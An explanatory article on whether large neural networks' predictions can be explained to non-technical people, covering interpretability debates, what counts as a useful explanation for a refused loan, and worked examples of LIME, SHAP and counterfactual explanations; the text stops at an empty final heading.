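# Can the predictions of large neural networks be explained to non-technical people?

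## What do people mean when they say a model's prediction cannot be explained?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. Hospitals and insurers use networks to estimate risks, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones that write an answer a word at a time. Each output, such as a risk score, a diagnosis or the next word of an answer, is called a prediction. The rules that lead from input to output form during training on examples, without a programmer writing them, and even a network's builders often can't give a good explanation of why it made a particular prediction. Researchers call the search for such explanations interpretability or explainability. Some of them doubt that large networks can be explained, while others think explanations can be found with enough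 work.

The problem is older than chatbots. Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, built a neural network that found patterns in a large insurance company's customer records. He could not explain it to the company because, he said, "they didn't have the training in machine learning." Aaron Bornstein, who told the story in Nautilus in 2016, doubted that training would have helped, since even experts do not fully understand how these networks work. Malioutov also offered the insurer a less accurate model made of rules that he could describe in simple terms. The insurer chose that model, although the firm was mathematically sophisticated and every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

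### How a network arrives at a prediction

In a toy example of the mechanism, a network estimates the risk that a borrower will default. Its two input factors (the information given to the model) are income and missed payments, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Both numbers go to two small units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative.

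- First neuron: −1 × income + 2 × missed payments + 0.1
- Second neuron: 1.5 × income − 1 × missed payments + 0
- Output: 0.8 × first neuron − 1.2 × second neuron − 0.2

For a borrower with an income of 0.4 and missed payments of 0.9, the first neuron outputs 1.5. The second neuron's total is −0.3, so it outputs zero. The network's output is 1.0, which a standard formula, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), converts to a probability of 73 percent.

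The nine weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay the same for every borrower. The 1.5 and the 0 are activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes to make a prediction for this borrower. In a real network, a training program sets the parameters. It starts with random values, compares the network's outputs with the known outcomes of many past cases, and repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error.

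Large networks work the same way, with many layers of neurons feeding one another. AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network when Bornstein wrote, has more than 60 million weights. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) discusses models with trillions of parameters. Someone reading one number a second would finish AlexNet in about two years and a trillion-parameter model in about 31,700 years. A language model also has to convert text into numbers before it outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 300 words takes at least 300 predictions.

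Anyone who has a model's parameters can print all of them, record every activation, and replay the computation exactly if they also recorded any random choices. This gives them the arithmetic behind a prediction, but not the purpose of each step. A programmer writes each step of ordinary software for a purpose, which is usually clear from the code. Training produces no such explanation, and Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) explains that what a network has learned is spread across the strengths of many connections.

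That article describes an early case from 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small network to steer a Humvee. It worked well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved. Pomerleau had programmed the system himself and could read any number in it, but he found the cause only by testing its responses to many different images. The network had been using the grassy roadside to determine the direction of the road, and the appearance of the bridge disrupted its steering.

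### The claim and the reply

The claim that nobody can explain these predictions comes most forcefully from people who build the models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a system summarises a financial document, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it uses one word rather than another or why it sometimes gets something wrong. Sam Altman, the head of rival company OpenAI, told a summit in Geneva in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability," according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Philosophers now treat the difficulty as established. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that even computer scientists struggle to understand why a given input produces a certain output.

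Amodei's claim is about what researchers cannot yet explain "at a specific or precise level". His essay also reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million internal features, meaning patterns in the activations that researchers can match to a concept, in one medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. He bets that within five to ten years interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in advanced models, much as an MRI scan does in a patient. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the field, went further in 2024. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* reports that, for fundamental reasons, he does not expect anyone ever to interpret the inside of neural networks, though he allows that researchers may find interesting clues.

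In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the computer scientist Robert West warned that AI systems now help to design other AI systems, in cycles that "can outpace human understanding." According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, but do not ask for an account of every parameter. They think that even partial understanding helps to catch risks early.

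The reply starts from the fact that everything inside a network can be observed. Hyperdimensional's October 2026 essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* grants that nobody truly understands how language models work, but points out that researchers have "perfect information about what is going on inside a neural network." Unlike biologists, who struggle to get data, a network's owner can record everything, rerun the same case a thousand times, or switch off one neuron and see whether the prediction changes. On this view, "cannot be explained" means that nobody has yet summarised this information.

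Henry (2026) makes a similar point in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, after hearing a physicist tell a university audience that AIs are black boxes. He agrees that nobody fully understands them, but denies that nobody can look inside. He compares them to a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does, and he sees no reason to call the worm a black box on that account. The comparison helps him less than he thinks, because four decades of work on 302 neurons give little reason to expect that effort will explain a large network. However, a network's parameters include the exact strength of each connection, which the worm's wiring diagram does not.

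*Explaining ML models to stakeholders and auditors* (Taylor, Hoier and Carpenter, 2022), guidance for actuaries, advises them to stop looking for meaning in a network's components and to study how its outputs respond to its inputs. It says that a network's results are "perfectly explainable" when understood this way. Its later description of the models as "grey boxes", many aspects of which can be explained "to some extent", is easier to defend.

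Cammarata makes the boldest version of this reply. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped establish the view he now rejects, which is that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neuron, so studying single neurons reveals little. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it detects V shapes. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

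His 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7 percent, but it used a different model and a different measure, so the two figures do not show a trend. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. On GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons. Some of that gain may come from a looser standard. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's idea of a single meaning is too loose and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability."

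Shone and Dunlap (2026) lend Cammarata some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that although a model's knowledge of a fact usually involves many neurons, those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable. But even a complete list of what each neuron represents would not explain a prediction, because someone would still have to work out which neurons mattered for that prediction and how they acted together.

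### What "cannot" can mean

People who make this argument often conflate several obstacles. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the algorithms themselves and the scale at which they run. She separated them because the remedy depends on the obstacle.

In the simplest case, people mean that the model is secret. A customer who uses a company's model through a website sees only what goes in and what comes out. The owner could decide to disclose more, or a court could order it to, but research will not solve this problem. Disclosure alone may help the customer little, because the model is a file of several billion numbers.

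When the listener lacks training, someone can teach or translate. Taylor and Hoier suggest leading senior managers through a series of models, from a simple linear regression through decision trees to the neural network, so that they can choose the level of complexity they are comfortable with. This takes patience and no new science, but the translator must have an explanation to translate, and Bornstein doubted that this was so in the IBM case.

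Burrell's last category contains two difficulties. One is size. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) uses the term "Humphreys opacity" for a process whose steps the responsible person cannot survey in time to make a decision. Every step in a network is easy arithmetic, but there are far too many of them. More effort helps, and machines can increasingly do the work. Cammarata, for example, proposes using large numbers of AI agents to run experiments on neurons. But this work produces a summary, which necessarily leaves something out.

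The other difficulty is that nobody may know the reason yet, just as Pomerleau did not know about the grass. He had to discover it, and no budget or deadline guarantees a discovery. Whether some reasons can never be found is a separate, more theoretical dispute. Developers may also cause part of the difficulty themselves. Bryon Aragam, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Can we open AI's black box?*, holds that one can build the biggest and deepest network "and still have interpretability baked in from the beginning." If he is right, some of the work belongs before training, and skipping it makes the model harder to explain later.

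A lender who tells a rejected applicant that "the model is a black box" could mean any of these things. When people say, as they often do, that even the data scientists cannot explain the prediction, they are referring only to the model's size and to missing knowledge about how it works. Neither justifies secrecy or a failure to pass on in plain words what the data scientists do know.

### One prediction or the whole model

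People who ask for an explanation may also want either a local one, which accounts for one prediction, or a global one, which accounts for how the model behaves in general. The two can differ widely, as the toy network shows with a second borrower, who has an income of 0.9 and missed payments of 0.1. For this borrower, the first neuron passes on zero, the second passes on 1.25, and the risk comes out at 15 percent. For the first borrower, a small change in missed payments moves the output (before the final squeeze) twice as much as an equal change in income. For the second, a small change in income moves it 1.5 times as much as an equal change in missed payments. Averaged over the two borrowers, the factors are about equally important, which is a fair summary of the model but doesn't describe either prediction.

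The actuaries' guidance illustrates the same distinction with two kinds of plot. One shows the average effect of an input factor, such as type of injury, on the total an insurer sets aside for claims. The other shows a separate line for each claim. The average may be enough for a finance director who approves the model, but a claimant has reason to ask for the line that represents their own claim.

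### True to the model, or merely convincing

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the prediction, and plausible if it sounds right to a person. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Bornstein's article has an example of each case.

Researchers at Virginia Tech trained a network to answer questions about pictures, such as whether a window had drapes. It answered about as accurately as the best humans. The network took in one small patch of the image at a time, so the researchers could follow where it looked. For the question about drapes, it started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if there was a bed there. Apparently, windows with drapes tended to be in bedrooms in the training pictures. Someone asked to guess how the network answered would probably say, plausibly but wrongly, that it found the window and checked for drapes.

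Conversely, an explanation can be faithful to the model and the data but seem absurd to an expert. At the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a team used several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. One model produced readable rules, including a rule to send home patients who also had asthma, even though asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, where they did so well that asthma appeared in the data to lower their risk. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who described the episode, were sure that the study's neural networks, which were more accurate, had learned the same pattern. With the networks alone, the team might not have noticed it. Changing the explanation to make it more plausible to doctors would have hidden a pattern they needed to know about.

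Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds rule-based models, sees a danger in explaining a complex network after it has been built, because many explanations may fit. "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?" she asks. Jason Yosinski's work shows how someone could do this without intending to mislead. He identified a neuron in an image network that seemed to respond to faces. To check what such neurons detect, his software adjusts a picture, pixel by pixel, until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. For neurons in AlexNet, this produced ghostly but recognisable images of the expected objects. But he had constrained the software to the kinds of structure found in real photographs. When he removed that constraint, the software still produced images that the network labelled with maximum confidence, but they looked like pure static to people.

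## What would count as an explanation for someone who has to rely on the prediction?

A bank that refuses a loan could give the applicant a printout of every weight and activation in its network. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, which first appeared in 2018, Sheh and Monteath (2026) accept that such a printout is arguably an explanation, but one that nobody could understand or use. A useful explanation is far shorter, and its content depends on how people explain things to each other and on what the reader has to decide.

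### What people want to know when they ask why

AI researchers have mostly relied on intuition to decide what makes a good explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew instead on more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy. He found that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind, though they often don't mention the alternative.

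In Miller's example, a program labels a picture of a small creature as a spider, and a user asks why the label isn't "beetle". The program's answer is that the creature has eight legs, while beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but one difference is enough to answer the question. Someone who had expected an octopus would need another answer, since octopuses have eight legs too.

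A refused borrower may be comparing the refusal with any of several outcomes, and a standard letter can address only one of them. If she expected the bank to say yes, the explanation may be her credit-card debt. If the bank approved her brother last week, the explanation may be that he has been in his job longer. If it approved her last year on the same income and debts, the bank may have retrained its model since then, and nothing about her finances would explain the change.

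The comparison also makes the explainer's job easier. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on Miller's survey, points out that someone who knows the difference between two cases can answer fully without knowing every cause of either. A bank using a large network might therefore find out what separates a refusal from an approval without accounting for every parameter.

Miller also found that people rarely expect an explanation to list every cause. They pick one or two from a list that may be endless, and biases affect which ones they pick. An explainer can exploit this freedom to choose by giving whichever cause is convenient. People also expect an explanation to take account of what they already know, and they expect to be able to ask a follow-up question.

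People find statistical explanations less satisfying than causal ones, which makes networks awkward to explain. When the user in Miller's example asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, it can only reply that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider". Similarly, a bank's network may have learned that borrowers with a certain pattern of spending default more often, without any information about why.

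Miller's findings are about what makes an explanation plausible, and an explanation that meets them all may still be unfaithful.

### When a simpler account is good enough

An explanation with one or two causes leaves out nearly everything the network computed. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explaining Explanations to Society* that a proper explanation must be both understandable and "complete", meaning true to the model. They don't count a simple formula that imitates the network as complete. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude almost any explanation that a borrower could follow.

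Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that scientists have long explained things using deliberate falsehoods, which philosophers call idealisations. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't affect one another. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this barely changes how the gas behaves, and the false assumption helps students see what they can ignore. Similarly, the London Underground map is more useful because it distorts the routes of the tunnels.

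Sullivan contrasts these with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the simplification later had to be removed.

On the theory that Sullivan applies, a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She turns this into a check on explanations of AI models. Let b be the bank's network, X all the input factors on an application, and Y any of those that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if

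b(X − Y) = b(X),

which means that the network makes the same decision when someone takes Y away. A different check asks whether a simpler stand-in model makes the same decisions as the network for every applicant. This is less informative about reasons, because a stand-in can reach the same decisions by a different route. When Sullivan wrote, she knew of no experiment that applied the first check, and she doubted that the most popular methods would reliably pass it.

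Sullivan's argument answers the complaint that every simplified explanation is false, but it also shows why lay readers are at more risk than scientists. A physicist knows that the gas law fails at high pressure, but a borrower doesn't know where the bank's explanation fails unless someone tells her. Tekkesinoglu (2026) argues in *When Explanations Deceive* that explanations can mislead people without anyone intending it, through a mixture of technical limits, human biases and the priorities of the organisation that provides them.

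Understanding a model is also different from understanding the world. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 percent of its neighbours were of the other kind, until no coin needed to move. The coins ended up in separate clusters. Anyone can follow every move, but the model could not explain segregation in real cities until researchers found some evidence that people move for this kind of reason.

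Sullivan thinks a shortage of such evidence limits what people can learn from neural networks more than the networks' opacity does. A bank that knew exactly how its network used a borrower's postcode would still need evidence that where borrowers live is related to whether they repay their loans.

### Five questions about one refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its neural network rates her as too risky. Her postcode raised her risk score the most. Her credit-card debt raised it less, but paying off the debt would have brought the score under the bank's limit.

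Several people now have a stake in the prediction. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) sort such stakeholders by how they relate to the system, from the people it affects to the courts, and by why they want an explanation. The table adapts their approach to the loan.

| Who asks | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What can I change or contest? | A realistic change that would reverse the decision, the main reasons for it, and the data the bank used |
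| Loan officer | Should I overrule it? | Anything relevant that the network lacked or handles badly |
| Manager | Is it safe to deploy? | How the network behaves across all applicants, and where it fails |
| Auditor | Is it lawful and fair? | Results for different groups of people, and the origin of the training data |
| Judge | What was actually done? | A record of the data, the model version and the human decisions in this case |

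"Pay off your cards" is a good answer for an applicant who wants the van. It is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the prediction to change. But it leaves out the postcode, which mattered more, and so puts the blame on her spending, much as the Dutch model put the blame on farms. Sullivan thinks such advice is legitimate only if the reader knows it is a recommendation and not an account of the reasons. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs to know about the postcode.

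The advice also has to work in real life. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a borrower who would have got the loan if she had earned another $1,000 a month. They point out that she may be able to earn that much more one day, but can't change a factor such as her ethnicity. But if she has to change jobs to earn more, and the network also counts time in the current job, her score may get worse.

The loan officer can already see the card debt on the application, so it would be more useful to learn that the network had no information about the delivery contract the applicant signed last week. The officer also has a personal reason to ask. McDermid and colleagues note that expert users may be legally and morally accountable for the consequences of acting on a prediction.

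The manager needs a global explanation of the network, because she has to decide whether the bank should use it at all, and explaining one refusal is little help with that. Even a good record of accuracy can be misleading. Gilpin and colleagues describe a program that identified breast cancer in scans very accurately because it had learned to recognise the resolution of the scanner, which happened to correlate with cancer in its data. Nobody could have found this in the accuracy figures, and the program would probably fail at a hospital with different equipment.

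The postcode matters to the auditor because it may stand in for ethnicity. One case can raise this suspicion, but to test it, the auditor needs thousands of cases and an account of how the network came to use postcodes. Gilpin and colleagues describe a recruiting program that Amazon trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and abandoned because it favoured men. Sheh and Monteath use the term "model" explanation for an account that covers both how training produced the model and how the model used its inputs. They find that researchers have largely neglected such explanations.

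A judge wants to know what happened to a particular loan application on a particular day. According to Sullivan, an engineer looking for faults can work with the most probable reason for a decision, but people asking about their own case may want the actual reason. Part of the answer lies outside the network, in who chose the training data, who set the risk limit, and whether the loan officer read the file before signing. McDermid and colleagues argue that explanation methods only describe how a model reached its output, and that any justification has to come from the people who built and approved the model.

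A single explanation cannot do all of this, because the advice that helps the applicant get her van omits what the auditor is looking for, and the auditor's statistics don't help the applicant. Giving everyone all the explanations wouldn't work either. Several explanations at once can confuse people, as Sullivan warns, and there is no agreed rule for weighing explanations that conflict. The bank would do better to prepare a separate explanation for each person and check that the explanations are consistent.

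### What stakeholders say they want

Interviews and surveys suggest that many people are less curious about a model's internals than researchers are. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, reviewed earlier studies and found that stakeholders want to understand the input data as well as the model's behaviour. They cite a 2023 study by Hoffman and others in which users prioritised the inputs over the model's internals. In a 2020 study by Hepenstal and McNeish, stakeholders stressed understanding the data and how well it was measured.

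Rossberg and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Most people understand income, but hardly anyone could say what "character" means here or how the bank measured it. Research into the network's neurons would not help them.

The team developed a questionnaire to find such problems before a company trains its model. They refined it through interviews with experts, two focus groups of lay people and a pilot with 89 participants, then tested it on 1,440 more. Respondents say whether they understand what an input factor means, how it is measured, and why it might be relevant to the prediction. Their answers show how well they think they understand, which may be better than they really do. The questionnaire also applies only to data that fits in a table. Chatbot users already understand the input because they wrote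 it, and they will want to know something else.

For loans and medical risk scores, however, the finding is good news, because a bank can say what data it used, where it got them and what each item means without solving any of the scientific problems of interpretability. The US standards agency, NIST, has begun drafting guidance on what developers should tell the public about their models and datasets.

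It is less clear how many people affected by predictions receive any explanation. Gilpin and colleagues judged in 2019 that the leading methods served programmers and experts, but not end users or policymakers. They based this on published methods, so it doesn't show what banks or hospitals send to people. Their conclusion fits Miller's view that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay person.

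### Three tests for an explanation

The loan case suggests asking whether any explanation is faithful to the model, whether this particular person can understand it, and whether it helps them with what they have to do. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treats understanding as the whole purpose of an explanation, while Gilpin and colleagues ask for both understanding and faithfulness. The third question is necessary because an explanation can be faithful and clear and still not help the loan officer decide.

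Making an explanation easier to understand often makes it less faithful to the model. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for software that detects fake reviews, describes how users may find an explanation opaque or arbitrary when it reflects the model's internals. Users find explanations useful and persuasive when they follow the way people normally explain things, but these explanations may have little to do with what the model did.

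Sheh and Monteath think a plausible explanation is sometimes enough. When a service robot does something surprising, they write, its owner may be better off with an explanation that is easy to accept than with the true one. This is reasonable when little depends on the answer. But they also warn that the user may be unable to tell whether an explanation came from the real decision process. A borrower given a plausible but false explanation could spend a year fixing the wrong problem, so an explanation that somebody has to rely on must be faithful as well as plausible.

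*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes measuring whether an explanation helps by comparing the decisions people could make with it to those they could make without it. The paper applies this measure to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and most of the explanations added almost nothing useful to what people had already worked out for themselves. The researchers could have predicted that disappointing result. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they are missing. For the loan officer, this favours an explanation that mentions the missing contract over one that mentions the card debt.

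NIST (2021) proposed four principles for explainable AI that partly match these tests:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes.
- Meaningful: individual users can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

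Among NIST's four principles, "explanation accuracy" is the test of faithfulness and "meaningful" is the test of understanding. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) write in the NIST draft that "one size fits all explanations do not exist", and Jonathon Phillips adds in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) that an explanation good enough for an engineer might not work for somebody with another background. But none of the principles requires an explanation to help with a task. A bank could satisfy all four with an accurate, readable letter that gives the applicant nothing to act on.

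The principle of knowledge limits concerns the system rather than the explanation, so none of the three tests corresponds to it. It may still be the most valuable of the four principles to the loan officer. If the network gives no score for an application unlike any in its training data, a person has to decide, and nobody is tempted by a convincing explanation to rely on a bad prediction.

### Winning trust and deserving it

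Companies and researchers often say they want explanations in order to build trust. Building trust can mean getting people to trust the model, or giving them good grounds for deciding whether to trust it. Sullivan notes that the creators of LIME, a well-known explanation method, named user trust as their motive, and that other researchers later showed LIME could be used to manipulate that trust.

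A merely persuasive explanation increases trust in good and bad models alike, while an explanation that provides grounds for trust should make people trust a bad model less. The readable rule that sent asthma patients home had this effect on the pneumonia team in Pittsburgh. If a bank judges its explanations by how much customers trust the network afterwards, it will count an explanation that rightly lowers their trust as a failure.

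Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, who ran a user study on deceptive explanations, argue that people tend to trust explanations too much and to rely too heavily on systems that seem transparent. Output that follows best practice in explainable AI can still mislead them. McDermid and colleagues add that an explanation creates unjustified trust when its presentation makes it seem more rigorous or complete than it is.

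A better goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a prediction when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Explanations can help with this, but so can other evidence. Sheh and Monteath list competence, honesty and alignment (the absence of an ulterior motive) as things a system must demonstrate before people trust it. An account of why the network refused one loan is little evidence of its competence, which the bank can measure more directly by checking how many past borrowers with similar scores repaid. The loan officer needs that figure as well as the reasons, because an unreliable model's prediction is a poor basis for refusing a loan even when it is clearly explained.

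## Can a prediction be explained from the outside, by varying its inputs?

In the explanation methods that companies use most, someone changes the inputs, runs the model again and records how the prediction changes, without examining the inside of the network. Pomerleau did much the same with his Humvee. These methods require only the ability to run the model, so they work even on a model that a bank rents from another company and cannot inspect. The results are after-the-fact explanations, because a separate procedure produces them and the model itself was not built to be understood.

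LIME and SHAP are the best-known feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each input factor contributed to a prediction. A small example illustrates both these methods and counterfactual explanations, such as "pay off your cards", and shows how they differ. A bank's network predicts an applicant's risk of default from her debt and her missed payments, and the bank refuses any loan with a predicted risk above 0.35.

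| Input factors supplied to the network | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Debt only | 0.20 |
| Missed payments only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 |

A network needs a number for every input factor, so the bank can't leave one blank. Instead, it substitutes values from other applicants and averages the resulting predictions. To keep the example simple, we assume that this average equals the prediction for someone with a typical value of the missing factor.

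Debt alone raises the risk by 0.10 and missed payments alone raise it by 0.20, but together they raise it by 0.50. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination. Attribution methods have to divide it between the two factors, and this causes much of the trouble with them.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply near a single case, just as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. LIME works as follows:

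1. Break the case into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make thousands of variants of the case by removing pieces at random.
3. Run the model on each variant and record the prediction.
4. Give more weight to the variants that most resemble the original.
5. Find the simple formula that best matches the weighted predictions. It adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each piece present, and uses only a few pieces.

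Those amounts are the explanation. The loan example has only four variants, including the original. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, the two variants with one factor missing have 0.5 each, and the variant with both missing has 0.2. The best-fitting formula then adds 0.24 for the debt and 0.34 for the missed payments. As a sentence for the applicant:

*"In cases like yours, debt adds about 24 percentage points to the predicted risk and missed payments add about 34."*

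The formula gives her a risk of 0.58, while the network gives 0.60, so the explanation doesn't quite match the network even here. The amounts also depend on how the variants are weighted. If all four count equally, debt gets 0.20 and missed payments get 0.30. If nearly all the weight is placed close to the original case, they get almost 0.30 and 0.40. The applicant never sees this weighting, but it can raise the reported effect of her debt by almost half.

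Ribeiro and his co-authors tested whether LIME finds what a model really uses by trying it on simple models that relied on at most ten words per review, so they knew which words it should find. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but weaker evidence that it works on large networks, where nobody knows which inputs the model really uses.

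LIME can also expose a bad model. One program sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On web pages from elsewhere, the program's accuracy fell to 57 percent. A version trained on cleaned-up data scored 69 percent on those pages, though it had scored lower on the original test. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, mostly chose the version trained on cleaned-up data once they saw explanations of both.

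In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier, and 12 suspected it was relying on the snow. After the students saw which patches of the photographs had influenced its predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

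The inventors acknowledged two limits. If the model responds in complicated ways even to small changes in the input, no simple formula will fit its behaviour. The pieces being varied may also be unsuitable for explaining the prediction. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" reacts to the colour of the whole picture, which nobody can discover by removing patches.

### SHAP: dividing a prediction into shares

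Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's adjustable weights with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In their method, SHAP, the players are the input factors, and the payout is the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

The calculation reveals the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each factor adds. The loan example has two orders:

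- Debt first: the risk goes from 0.10 to 0.20 and then to 0.60, so debt adds 0.10 and missed payments add 0.40.
- Missed payments first: the risk goes from 0.10 to 0.30 and then to 0.60, so missed payments add 0.20 and debt adds 0.30.

Debt's share is the average of 0.10 and 0.30, which is 0.20. The share for missed payments is the average of 0.40 and 0.20, which is 0.30. In general, the share φ<sub>i</sub> of factor i is

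φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ F∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the set of all factors, S is any group of them that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the factors in S are known. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when i is also known. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which the factors before i are exactly those in S, and with two factors it is always one half. The number of groups doubles with every extra factor and passes a million at 20, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

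Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of adding up shares that meets three conditions. The shares must sum to the prediction, a factor that is absent must get nothing, and if the model changes so that a factor contributes more, its share must not fall. The applicant's sentence now has figures that add up:

*"The average predicted risk is 10 percent. Your debt added 20 points and your missed payments added 30, which makes 60."*

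But she will probably misread it. She needs to get below 35 percent, and taking 20 points from 60 leaves 40, so paying down her debt looks useless. The table shows that with a typical level of debt her risk would be 30 percent, and the bank would lend. Lowering her debt also removes the extra risk from the combination of debt and missed payments, half of which SHAP included in the share for missed payments. Changing either factor alone would have turned the refusal into an approval, but the shares alone don't show this.

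### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed skipping the shares and reporting a change that reverses the decision. Their standard example is an applicant whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. For the applicant in the table, there are two such sentences:

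*"We would have approved your loan if your debt had been at a typical level."*

*"We would have approved your loan if you had missed no more payments than a typical applicant."*

She can act on the sentence about debt. She can't undo missed payments, but if the bank's record of them is wrong, she knows from the other sentence that correcting it would get her the loan. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and argued that explanations can do all three without describing the model's internal logic. The EU's top court has since indicated that information of this kind can be enough.

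To find a counterfactual, a program searches for new inputs x′ that are as close as possible to the applicant's real inputs x but give the desired prediction y′. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model and d measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. The program raises λ until the prediction is near enough to the target. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

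The explanation depends heavily on how distance is measured. In one experiment, the team trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a crude measure of distance, the program's proposed changes for one student included a race of 0.3, though the only real values were 0 for white and 1 for black. When the researchers restricted race to those two values, the proposed changes included an earlier grade average of −1.6. The results became sensible once the researchers divided each change by how much that factor normally varies and added the changes up in a way that favours altering few factors. The explanation for one student was then that an exam score of 34.0 would have led to an average prediction.

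The published results cover five students. The counterfactuals for the two black students included becoming white, which was direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only the exam score, although the same network made those predictions. A counterfactual that leaves out race is therefore not evidence that race had no effect on the prediction.

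The method also assumes that each factor can change while the others stay the same, which may not be possible in real life. For photographs, it tends to find changes that are too small for people to see but give the picture a completely different label. A description of such a change is true of the network but explains nothing to a person. The researchers concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable as explanations for images.

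### Different methods give different reasons

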